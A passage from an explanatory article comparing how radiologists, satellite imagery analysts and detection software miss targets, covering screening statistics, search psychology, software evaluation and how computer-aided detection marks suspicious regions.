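# Why experts keep a human in the loop when software searches medical and satellite images

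## The search task and the roles people and software can take in it

Visual search in medical and satellite imaging means looking through large images for small things that are seldom there. A radiologist looks for a tumour in a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. An imagery analyst looks for a vehicle, a missile site or a collapsed building in a satellite image. Software has helped with both jobs for decades, and neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, now do much of the searching. Most imaging programmes still keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must examine or approve each case before the result counts.

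People make many mistakes in this work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, estimated that expert readers in Europe, Australasia and North America miss breast cancer in 90,000 women a year and send up to 7 million for unnecessary further tests. Comparable figures for satellite analysis are hard to find because of the nature of the task.

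### Two working days

In England's breast screening programme, the person who reads a mammogram may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a specially qualified radiographer. Readers work through batches of 30 to 50 women, typically without a break and at about two women a minute, according to the protocol of a trial of reading order, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the time stamps from that trial and found a median of 36 seconds a woman and a mean of 69, because some cases take much longer than the rest. The reader either returns each woman to routine screening or recommends recall, which means calling her back for further tests.

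English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. The American minimum is 480, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021). In the trial data, screening found cancer in 8,761 of 1,069,566 women, or one in 122. A reader working in batches of 35 therefore reads about three and a half batches for every cancer that screening finds, which takes a little over two hours.

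In double reading, two readers judge each breast screening image independently, and a third reader or a group arbitrates if they disagree. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, the second reader increases the number of cancers found by about 10 per cent but, without arbitration, also adds recalls. In practice, the two readings are often not fully independent, as most of the 46 centres in the English trial let the second reader see the first reader's decision. European guidelines recommend double reading, but a shortage of breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. That shortage is a major reason for the interest in software.

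The satellite analyst's work is less uniform. *Imagery Analyst (Hiring Event)* (2026), a job advertisement from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that interprets satellite images, lists other duties such as planning what the satellites should collect, filling intelligence databases and combining imagery with other sources. Lopez reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* that the agency's analysts may spend up to half their time on routine activity at places that everybody already watches.

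Broad area search is the part of an image analyst's job closest to the radiologist's. The analyst goes over a whole region for a kind of object that could be anywhere in it. For *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) timed three students with several hundred hours of imagery experience as they tried to mark every missile site in about 94,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. After an hour's briefing and some sample pictures, the students needed between 42 and 77 hours each. They were not professional analysts, so their speed is only a rough guide. The area held 16 known sites by the end of the study, which works out to nearly four hours of average search time per site. According to *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks*, a single commercial satellite image covers over 64 square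 kilometres and 250 million pixels, while the object of interest may be only some ten pixels across. The study area would fill about 1,500 such images.

Mammogram readers and satellite image analysts both spend hours looking at normal tissue or ordinary ground, some of which resembles the target, and both know that people may die if they miss something. The mammogram reader knows where the examination ends and must give one answer for each woman, but the analyst has no set boundary and must decide where to look, how closely, and when an area is done.

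They also learn about their mistakes in different ways. A recalled woman has tests that show whether she has cancer. If the readers do not recall a woman who has a tumour, doctors may later diagnose it as an interval cancer, meaning one found after a clear screening and before the next is due. In England there are about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 9 cancers found by screening, according to the NHS guidance *Breast screening*. Reviewers then re-examine the earlier images. In 80 per cent of cases they see no cancer, in 13 per cent they see changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7 per cent they see something most readers would have caught. Clear reader error therefore accounts for roughly one interval cancer per 5,000 women screened.

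The analyst has no such second chance to discover a missed site. Marcum and colleagues began with a public list of 14 sites as their ground truth, the independent record of where the targets are. All three students marked the same two places that were missing from the list, and the researchers accepted both as real. If the students had missed them, their scores would have been too high, because those misses would not have been counted. Any site that remains undiscovered is left out of everyone's scores.

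### Measuring a search

The standard measures all come from four counts. The table shows them, scaled to 10,000 women, for standard double reading in MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that compared it with software-supported reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the rate of cancers found at screening (5.0 per 1,000). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate of interval cancers (1.76 per 1,000) and the specificity.

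| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 50 | 149 | 199 |
| Not recalled | 18 | 9,783 | 9,801 |
| Total | 68 | 9,932 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of images or places that contain a target, here 68 in 10,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the searcher finds, here 50 of 68, or about 74 per cent. Specificity is the share of target-free images or places that the searcher correctly passes, here 9,783 of 9,932, or 98.5 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real targets, here 50 of 199, or about 25 per cent. About three in four recalled women are healthy, even though the readers judge healthy women correctly 98.5 per cent of the time, because almost all the women screened are healthy.

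Sensitivity and specificity both shift when a reader becomes quicker or slower to raise an alarm. d' (d-prime) measures the ability to tell targets from non-targets separately from that readiness. It equals z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity), where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve. For the figures in the table, z(0.74) is about 0.64 and z(0.015) is about −2.17, so d' is about 2.8. Equally skilled readers, with the same d', who recall women on weaker evidence might find 80 per cent of the cancers and recall 2.5 per cent of the healthy women. Among 10,000 women, they would find about four more cancers and raise about a hundred more false alarms.

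These figures depend on how long each programme waits for missed cancers to appear, so sensitivities from different programmes are not directly comparable. MASAI counted interval cancers over about two years, and England counts them over three. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of a Google system on English mammograms, reported a sensitivity of only 44 per cent for the first reader. Its follow-up ran to 39 months, past the next three-yearly appointment, and the reported rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 12 in the NHS guidance. Much of the gap between 44 and 74 per cent may therefore come from the longer follow-up, though a first reader alone also finds fewer cancers than a pair.

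Targets are rarer still in satellite search, so even a very high specificity can leave mostly false alarms. Marcum and colleagues used a neural network to classify 19.6 million small image tiles covering their Chinese study area. With the Swedish readers' specificity, it would have raised about 294,000 false alarms. It flagged only about 9,300 tiles, so its specificity was at least 99.95 per cent. Grouping neighbouring tiles left 2,100 candidate places. Even if these included all 16 real sites, fewer than one in a hundred was real.

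For the students' own search, Marcum and colleagues give sensitivity (75 to 94 per cent) and positive predictive value (86 to 100 per cent) but no specificity, since nobody can count the places where a person correctly saw nothing. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, avoided this problem by treating each satellite image as 100 separate patches. If searchers raise a false alarm on 30 per cent of empty images, the rate per patch is 1 − 0.7^(1/100), or about 0.36 per cent. The number 100 is a convention, and choosing a different number would change every d'. Comparisons between conditions on the same images are still valid, but comparing an analyst's d' with a radiologist's would mean very little.

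### What the software may be asked to do

In its most limited role, called computer-aided detection (CAD), software draws a box or circle around places on the image for a person to inspect. The person still searches the whole image and makes the decision.

One step up, the software also rates how suspicious a place or an examination is, with a human still in the loop. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on AI (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), shows a tumour that such a system outlined and scored. Four of 14 radiologists recalled the woman without the system's support, and 11 did with it. Ratings work less well for some cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, a program gave its top score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found but to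 only 44.5 per cent of the interval cancers.

Next comes triage, in which a software score decides who reads an image, how often and in what order. In MASAI, low and intermediate scores sent a woman's images to one radiologist and high scores sent them to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. A person read every examination, so the human stayed in the loop, though with less attention for most women. (Other trials give the software a vote, as a replacement for one of the two readers or as a third alongside them. There too a person sees every case.)

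In a satellite search, a person can approve every finding and still see only a small part of the land. Four novices who looked only at the 2,100 ranked candidates finished the Chinese search in about 42 minutes, with nearly the same overall accuracy as the students who had searched everything. They reviewed 0.15 per cent of the land, and the software alone cleared the other 99.85 per cent. The hospital equivalent would be autonomous triage, in which software reports the clearly normal images and no person reads them.

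At the highest level of automation, the software reports alone, as some products already do for part of their caseload. A person may still supervise it. In *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues distinguish a human on the loop from a human out of the loop. A human on the loop watches the software's overall performance and can step in, but the software decides the cases. When the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part under normal conditions. (Their "in the loop" is looser than the sense used for screening and covers any close collaboration in which the human contributes at least as much as the machine.) The volume of satellite work pushes it towards more automation. The system in *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) searched 119,000 square kilometres in two hours and reported 3,200 gas and oil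 wells. An analyst who checks every reported well is in the loop for the findings, while one who checks only a sample is on the loop.

Gadepally and colleagues suggest choosing the role by how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much confidence the machine deserves. They would leave grave decisions to people and give the machine trivial ones that it handles reliably. The rule is sensible but offers little guidance for the case that matters most here, where the stakes are high and the machine is also very good.

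### The claim from 2016

Kneusel and Mozer considered full automation as one answer to the trouble people have working with CAD, but set it aside because medical and remote-sensing experts were "not yet willing or able to hand the reins" to automated methods. They concluded that the best available aim was synergy between human and machine. In their own experiments with novices, the two together outperformed either alone.

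Willingness and ability are separate matters, and the claim was made ten years ago. Since then, the profession's official position has moved only partway. Schiaffino and colleagues accept that software could at least partly replace one of two screening readers. But they still class every commercial breast-imaging tool as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may overrule without explanation, because evidence on long-term outcomes is lacking. Five months later, Gommers and colleagues published interval-cancer results from the MASAI trial. Radiologists still read every examination in that trial, so it is evidence for teaming and only indirectly for automation.

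People who defend the human reader usually give three reasons, and different evidence would count against each.

One argument for keeping a human in the loop is that software alone misses too much, or fails when the images change. This argument would no longer hold if software alone matched the full human arrangement, including double reading, on unselected cases. The comparison would have to count interval cancers and show no rise in false alarms, and the result would have to hold after a change of scanner or population. Results so far are mixed. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, software alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. In a German study of over a million mammograms that Schiaffino and colleagues cite, software alone was less accurate than unaided radiologists. The Google system was more sensitive than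 the first reader on old images. But when researchers ran it live at 12 sites, the images differed from those it had been trained or tested on, a problem called distribution shift, and they had to reset its alarm threshold. The test is harder to run for satellite search, because it needs a region whose contents are already known from other sources.

Kneusel and Mozer describe two problems with trust in search software. When the software seems unreliable, people waste effort ignoring it, and when it seems reliable, they overlook targets it hasn't marked. Those who want to keep a human reader take this as a reason for caution about handing the search over to software. But if a reader's corrections made the combined result worse than the software's own, distrust would be a reason to remove the reader. Experts' reluctance proves little by itself, since they can be reluctant to use something that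 works.

One reason to keep a human in the loop is that somebody has to answer for a missed tumour or a false report of a missile site, and a named reader is the obvious candidate. Better accuracy does not weaken this reason. It would be weaker if a manufacturer, hospital or agency accepted liability for results that nobody had reviewed, and an injured patient could actually obtain redress. It would also be weaker if there were evidence that the person who signs has too little time or information to catch the software's errors, because that person would then take the blame for a result they had no real control over.

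## How people and software miss targets in different ways

*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reports that radiologists misread about a third of images that contain an abnormality, a rate that has hardly changed in seventy years. In ordinary practice, where most images are normal, they err in about 4 per cent of cases. Missed findings make up 60 to 80 per cent of the errors. Software also misses targets, but it searches differently, and pairing a person with a program helps only if the two tend to miss different ones.

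### How a person searches

Experts can detect signs of abnormality in an image before they move their eyes. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which radiologists saw X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly to look around. They still judged about 70 per cent correctly, compared with nearly all when they had unlimited time. After seeing a mammogram for a quarter of a second, experts could tell abnormal from normal at better than chance, but could only guess where the abnormality was. They also did better than chance with images of the opposite, healthy breast, and with mammograms taken three years before any cancer appeared. They seem to be responding to something in the general texture of the tissue.

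People look first in likely places because they can move their eyes only about four times a second, far too slowly to check every spot in a large image. *Visual search from lab to clinic and back* (Wolfe, 2014) explains how they narrow the search. One or two dozen basic features, such as colour, size and motion, can steer attention, so someone hunting for a lung nodule (a small lump) looks first at anything small, white and round. Knowledge of the scene narrows the search further. A shopper looks for cucumbers near the carrots, and an imagery analyst must similarly learn which things go together in a North Korean landscape, though some of that knowledge may not apply in another country.

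Experts search quickly partly because they have learned which areas to skip. In one study of CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices, radiologists searched only 26 per cent of the lung tissue, but that tissue contained 75 per cent of the nodules. The other 25 per cent were in tissue they never examined.

People can look at a target and still miss it. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the misses into three groups. In about 30 per cent of misses, the eyes never reached the nodule. In 25 per cent they rested on it briefly, and in 45 per cent they lingered or came back, but the clinician decided not to report it. A tool that made clinicians look everywhere would help with fewer than a third of these misses. The grouping is rough because it depends on how much a person takes in at one glance, and estimates of that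 differ even for lung nodules. Wu and Wolfe suspect that a larger share of missed targets go unseen in CT scans, where clinicians have to hurry through many more images.

Finally, the person has to decide when to stop. Nearly every screening examination ends without a find, so readers can't rely on stopping when they find something, as someone looking for a lost phone would. They also can't go by how much of the image is left, because people barely remember where they have looked. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had been. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. An analyst searching a whole province must rely on the same poor memory unless something else records which areas the analyst has covered.

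### Rare, second and unexpected targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images held one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether experts at work miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case, and they missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers (30 per cent). Nine months later, six of them read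 all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible, and the clinic's misses came largely from the circumstances of the reading.

It is harder to tell how much of this is due to rarity alone. The laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues answer that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have worked against their result. They think the main cause is that readers are more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. False alarms fell from 27 per cent of the healthy cases in the laboratory to 20 per cent in the clinic, though a difference of that size could be chance. The miss and false-alarm rates together give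 a d' of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, which suggests that the clinic readers may also have been worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found no such loss of overall accuracy at low prevalence.

Finding one target also makes people more likely to miss another. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, after an old theory that people feel satisfied with a first find and stop searching too soon. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid faint faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph came in versions with a hard-to-see face, an easy one or both, so the same hard face appeared both alone and with an easy one. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5 per cent of the hard faces when they appeared alone and 50.0 per cent when an easy face was also present. Among 60 people without medical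 training, the figures were 58.3 and 48.1 per cent.

The untrained group did stop searching early after finding one face. They searched for 16.5 seconds on average when they missed a hard face on its own, but only 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face and missed the hard one. Those who tended to stop sooner after finding one target also missed more second targets.

Earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, nobody tested the theory for about 30 years, and in the first test radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. But total time can hide differences within a case. In a later CT study that Hollingworth and colleagues cite, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices around an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others.

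Experience seems to offer little protection against missing a second lesion after finding a first. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) gave simulated mammograms to 34 people with breast imaging experience and 42 students. Across both groups, searchers found 52.2 per cent of lesions that appeared alone but only 29.6 per cent of matched lesions after finding a first one. The experienced group was faster but no more accurate. They could not zoom in or adjust the contrast as they would at work, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic.

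The same thing happens with real patients. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram clearly showed cancer there and a faint sign of a second cancer in her left breast. The readers overlooked the second cancer until a CT scan revealed it.

The best-known failure is missing a target that nobody expects. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last one. Twenty did not notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it, for about a third of a second on average. Their attention was set for small white spots, which the gorilla did not resemble.

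Radiologists lose nothing by ignoring a gorilla in a lung scan, since real lungs never contain one. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study with a more realistic surprise. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three missed the mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues doubt that every such miss is blindness to the unexpected, because radiologists know that other findings may turn up, and those who spot one may start looking for more.

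Expectation affects what radiologists find even without a trick. In another study from the same review, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading overlooked known lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who had been told what kind of lesion to look for found at least one lesion in 55 or 56 of the 60 patients.

### What people add

People often miss findings they aren't looking for, but they still catch many of them. Although their task was to find nodules, 17 of the 50 radiologists reported the breast mass and 35 reported the lymph nodes. A program that can only mark nodules would have reported neither.

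People also compare new images with older ones. In a study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists compared a woman's current mammogram with one from two or three years earlier. They were about 15 per cent faster and about 6 per cent more accurate when they flipped between the two images in the same place on the screen than when they viewed them side by side. In satellite work, an analyst who knows what stood at a base last week has a similar advantage over someone who sees only today's picture.

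Context, such as the patient's symptoms or a report from another source, can also affect whether a person finds the target. Waite and colleagues cite an analysis of 656 examinations in which a radiologist's error had delayed the diagnosis. The causes listed include a poor or misleading medical history, failure to consult earlier images, and relying too much on an earlier report, which can carry one reader's mistake into the next reading.

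### How software searches

Software covers the whole image and, unlike a person, doesn't act on a first impression or lose patience. The usual method for large images is to cut out a small window, score how closely it resembles a target, then move the window along and repeat until the whole image is covered. Some medical programs instead give the whole image one score. In both methods, a person sets a threshold, and every score above it becomes an alarm.

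Kneusel and Mozer built such a system to find McDonald's restaurants in satellite images of American towns. Their neural network judged windows of 100 by 100 pixels, one centred on every pixel, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contained about 812,000 windows. On separate test windows, the network had a sensitivity of 0.886 and a specificity of 0.995. With the threshold set to make the two equal, it correctly classified 97 per cent of both targets and non-targets.

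Even with those figures, the network raises many false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose it examines a million windows, of which 10 hold a target. On average, it finds 8.86 of the 10. It also raises false alarms on 0.5 per cent of the other 999,990 windows, or about 5,000, so only about one alarm in 565 is real.

If 6 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer, a reader with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98.5 per cent will on average find 4.8 cancers and recall 14.9 healthy women, so about one alarm in four is real. In Wolfe's example, which lies between the two, a good CAD system marks all 3 cancers among 1,000 women and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the rest.

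| | Satellite windows | Mammogram reader | Wolfe's CAD example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images or windows | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Targets | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 98.5% | 90% |
| Targets found | 8.9 | 4.8 | 3 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 15 | 100 |
| Alarms that are real | 1 in 565 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 34 |

The satellite network distinguishes targets from non-targets better than the mammogram reader does, with a d' of about 3.8 against 3.0. Its alarms are still less likely to be real, because its targets are much rarer. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds before the search multiplied by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). That multiplier is 177 for the network and 53 for the reader, but the network starts from odds of 1 to about 100,000 and the reader from 6 to 994.

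Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. If the network's scores follow the normal curves that d' assumes, it would find only about 3 of the 10 targets at a threshold strict enough that one alarm in four is real.

Real systems raise fewer false alarms than this because neighbouring windows overlap and tend to be wrong together. At a specificity of 0.995, about 4,000 windows in each of Kneusel and Mozer's images should be false alarms. After smoothing the scores and merging neighbours, their program drew an average of six boxes on each image. No image held more than one restaurant, so on average at least five of the six boxes were wrong.

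A person can clear false alarms quickly. At the pace of the novices who checked the Chinese missile-site candidates, 5,000 alarms would take about 100 minutes. But somebody who reads only the list of alarms cannot find the targets that fell below the threshold.

### Why good test results may not last

The arithmetic holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in use. A new region or population can change the system's scores, and so can a new scanner or satellite sensor, even if the tumours and vehicles are the same. Suppose a system has a specificity of 98.5 per cent. If new images raised the scores of healthy cases by half a standard deviation, false alarms would rise from 15 to about 47 per 1,000 healthy people. If they instead lowered the scores of cancers by the same amount, a sensitivity of 80 per cent would fall to about 63 per cent. Such a shift can call for a new threshold,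 as it did with Google's mammogram system, but a hospital will not know this unless it monitors the results.

Resetting the threshold works only if the scores still separate targets from everything else. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text on radiology tasks for which they had received no specific training. One of them, MedGemma, was the best of five at ranking MRI scans by how badly the patient's movement had blurred them, yet it called 92.7 per cent of the scans "severe". A better threshold could correct this. When the task was to name the type of each brain scan, MedGemma gave the same answer for 99.8 per cent of them and its scores ranked them no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped.

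A change in the kind of case can matter as much as a change of scanner. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model scored 59 per cent on published teaching cases, statistically level with expert radiologists. On RadLE's own set of difficult cases, the later GPT-5 scored 30 per cent and radiologists scored 83 per cent. Because the two tests used different models, the drop does not isolate the effect of the harder cases, but it shows that a good result on one collection of images guarantees little about results on another.

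Software can have a high average sensitivity and still miss nearly every target of one kind. A network that found 98.4 per cent of ordinary targets and none of a rare type that made up a tenth of the total would have an overall sensitivity of 88.6 per cent. The gap was smaller in the Norwegian mammogram study, where the program did far worse on interval cancers than on those found at screening. If the two kinds occurred in the same proportions as in England, it would still give its top score to 81 per cent of all cancers. One task in the 2026 test of vision-language models was to sort medical devices into three classes by their safety around MRI scanners. MedGemma never answered "MR Unsafe", the class where a mistake could injure somebody, while Gemma 4 identified between 67 and 69 per cent of each class.

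Software has even less information to work from when its training included no examples of a target. Kneusel and Mozer excluded restaurants without the chain's classic design from both the network's training and its testing. The network's sensitivity of 0.886 therefore applies only to classic restaurants. It doesn't measure how well the network would find a modern one, which a person might recognise from the car park and the drive-through lane. For a military analyst, the equivalent would be a new type of launcher.

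This problem is hard to measure because a test needs examples of things that developers did not foresee. *ClinEdge* (2026) comes fairly close with 32 unusual cases from real patients, many of them surgical. Seven current systems each passed between 16 and 25 per cent of the cases, which *ClinEdge* describes as within the reach of a surgical trainee. The systems' training data may well have included similar cases, so the result measures difficulty with unusual cases rather than wholly new ones.

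### What general-purpose models can now do

Older programs in this field each learned one task. General-purpose models can process an image together with a question in ordinary language and background information, which has removed some of the limits that software once had compared with a radiologist.

One such limit was software's lack of context. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that drafts a report from the current images, the patient's earlier images and the clinical background. Software can therefore now compare a scan with last year's, as people do, although according to the same paper most radiology models still handle a single type of image, usually the chest X-ray.

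Software can also answer most routine questions about a picture. On two standard sets of questions about medical images, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 64 and 80 per cent, according to *ClinFusion* (2026).

Software has improved quickly at hard diagnoses. GPT-5 scored 30 per cent on the RadLE cases in September 2025. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51 per cent for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 per cent for trainees. A second edition, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists in plain accuracy on this edition, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The same model had trailed radiologists by 32 points on the first set, so much of the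 narrowing must be due to the change of cases.

RadLE 2.0 also asks for a level of confidence with each answer. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. For a team of people and software, reliable confidence ratings matter more than accuracy, because a person who cannot tell the software's good answers from its bad ones has to check them all.

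These models are still much worse at finding things in an image than at describing them. *ABRA* (2026) gave ten models control of a radiology viewer and asked them to mark findings. When the test supplied the correct findings, the models scored between 0.69 and 1.00, which shows they could operate the viewer well enough. When they had to find the abnormalities themselves, they scored between 0.00 and 0.25. The gap was smaller but still large when they had to grade a breast examination on the standard scale of suspicion. Most models scored a perfect 1.00 with the findings supplied, but the best score without them was 0.64.

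Results on chest CT scans follow the same pattern. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* tested how well Gemma 4 and MedGemma identified scans with abnormalities, using either the radiologist's written report or the scan itself. The measure was the probability that a model rates a scan with an abnormality above one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was above 0.93 for both models when they used the reports, but 0.73 for Gemma 4 and 0.71 for MedGemma when they used the scans.

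Specialised programs are therefore still the right ones to compare with people when the task is search. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one such program working alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists did. General-purpose models are improving too quickly for their 2026 scores to be treated as a lasting limit. But RadLE and *ClinEdge* consist of deliberately chosen difficult cases, so even a high score on them would not show how many false alarms a model would raise among thousands of healthy people.

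### How far the errors differ

Kneusel and Mozer write that showing people a network's output is unlikely to help if the network and the people miss the same targets. Suppose a reader and a program each find 74 per cent of cancers, and the team counts a cancer as found if either of them flags it. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 7 per cent of the cancers (0.26 × 0.26) and the team would find 93 per cent. If they missed exactly the same cancers, the team would still find only 74 per cent. In both cases, the team would raise more false alarms than the reader or the program alone, unless somebody screened them out.

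Two human readers often miss the same cancers. In breast screening, a second reader adds about 10 per cent to the number of cancers found. If a pair finds 74 per cent of cancers, as in the Swedish trial, the first reader alone would find about 67 per cent, and the second would find only about a fifth of those the first missed. Two readers who each found 67 per cent, but whose misses were unrelated, would together find 89 per cent. Some cancers are hard to see, and many second readers know what the first one decided.

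Software appears to differ from a human reader rather more. In the Norwegian study, it gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening and 44.5 per cent of the interval cancers, which the readers had not caught. The two shares would have matched if its errors were unrelated to the readers' errors, so there is plainly some overlap. Applied to English rates, the Norwegian figures imply that people find 75 per cent of the cancers, the software flags 81 per cent, and at least one of them catches 86 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would catch 95 per cent.

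That calculation mixes figures from two countries and is probably too generous to the software. A reader would still have to agree with a top score before the woman had further tests. The 44.5 per cent is also surprising, because English reviewers see no cancer in 80 per cent of such women's earlier mammograms. Perhaps the program responds to faint changes in texture, like those that let experts sense trouble years before a cancer is found. It may also give high scores to breasts at greater risk of cancer without locating a tumour, which would leave a reader with nothing definite to look at.

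Evidence from satellite images is thinner. In the first four of Kneusel and Mozer's experiments, people searched grids of handwritten digits with help from a simulated classifier, whose errors were random and unrelated to how hard a digit was to see. This design in effect built in the different errors that let people and software do better together. The researchers point out that a real network's errors depend on the image, so they then tested one on the restaurant pictures. People and network together still did better than either alone, so their errors cannot have been identical, though the people were novices and might have missed things that a trained analyst would see.

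People and software probably differ most on the misses people make because targets are rare or because they stop searching early. A window-based program gives a second tumour the same score whether or not it has already found the first, and its threshold doesn't change after three hours without a find. It therefore has a good chance of catching these misses, like the seven cancers that the clinic missed and all six laboratory readers then found. It helps less when the target is faint or half hidden, because such targets are harder for both people and software to find.

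Training can also pass human errors on to the software. The public list of missile sites in south-eastern China left out two real sites, and a network trained on it would have learned to treat both as empty ground.

People and software may be most likely to miss the same findings when neither is looking for them. A nodule detector can't report a breast mass, and two-thirds of the radiologists who were searching for nodules also missed it. Hults and colleagues suggest an extra review by someone with a different task, who would be looking for the finding the first reader didn't expect. By the same reasoning, a radiologist searching for nodules might gain more from software that looks for breast masses than from a second opinion on the nodules.

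## Marking suspicious places for a human searcher

A program that makes different mistakes from a person can improve the person's search only if it presents its findings in a usable form. Most tools mark their findings on the image. Early CAD tools drew circles, boxes or arrows, and readers who had these marks sometimes missed more cancers than readers without them.

### From scores to marks

Kneusel and Mozer's restaurant-finding network gave scores from 0 to 1, which they turned into two kinds of mark. They first arranged the scores in a map that matched the photograph, then blurred the map so that neighbouring scores merged.

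Hard highlighting marks only places that score above a threshold. The program found the highest-scoring point on the map and drew a red square of 100 by 100 pixels around it. It then erased the scores in a slightly larger area, so that squares could not overlap, and moved to the next-highest point until no score above 0.5 remained. Each image had between 2 and 15 squares.

Soft highlighting has no threshold. The program tinted the grey photograph red, more strongly where the score was higher. It did not change the brightness of any pixel, so roofs and roads stayed visible.

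With a threshold of 0.5, a place that scores 0.51 gets the same box as one that scores 0.99, and a place that scores 0.49 gets no box. A searcher who sees only the boxes cannot tell strong candidates from weak ones. Soft marks show the difference, which is useful as long as the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of places with a score of 0.7 are targets.

Makers of satellite maps had shown confidence in this way for years. When software labels each pixel as forest, water or town, mapmakers may fade the doubtful labels towards white, weaken their colour, or let the user switch to a separate map of confidence. Kneusel and Mozer knew of no search tool that displayed its uncertainty. They wrote in 2016 that the marks in medical computer-aided detection (CAD) had hardly changed in twenty years.

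### Why boxes disappointed

A circle on an image helps people find what is inside it but can make them miss what is just outside. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, showed this with trainee radiologists who saw each X-ray for a fifth of a second. In one experiment, four trainees had to say whether there was a tumour inside a small region and whether there was another just outside it. A signal beforehand always indicated where the region was, and on some images a circle also surrounded it. With the circle, they found 81 per cent of the tumours inside the region, up from 59 per cent without it, but only 18 per cent of those just outside, down from 35 per cent, even though they knew that a tumour was equally likely in either place.

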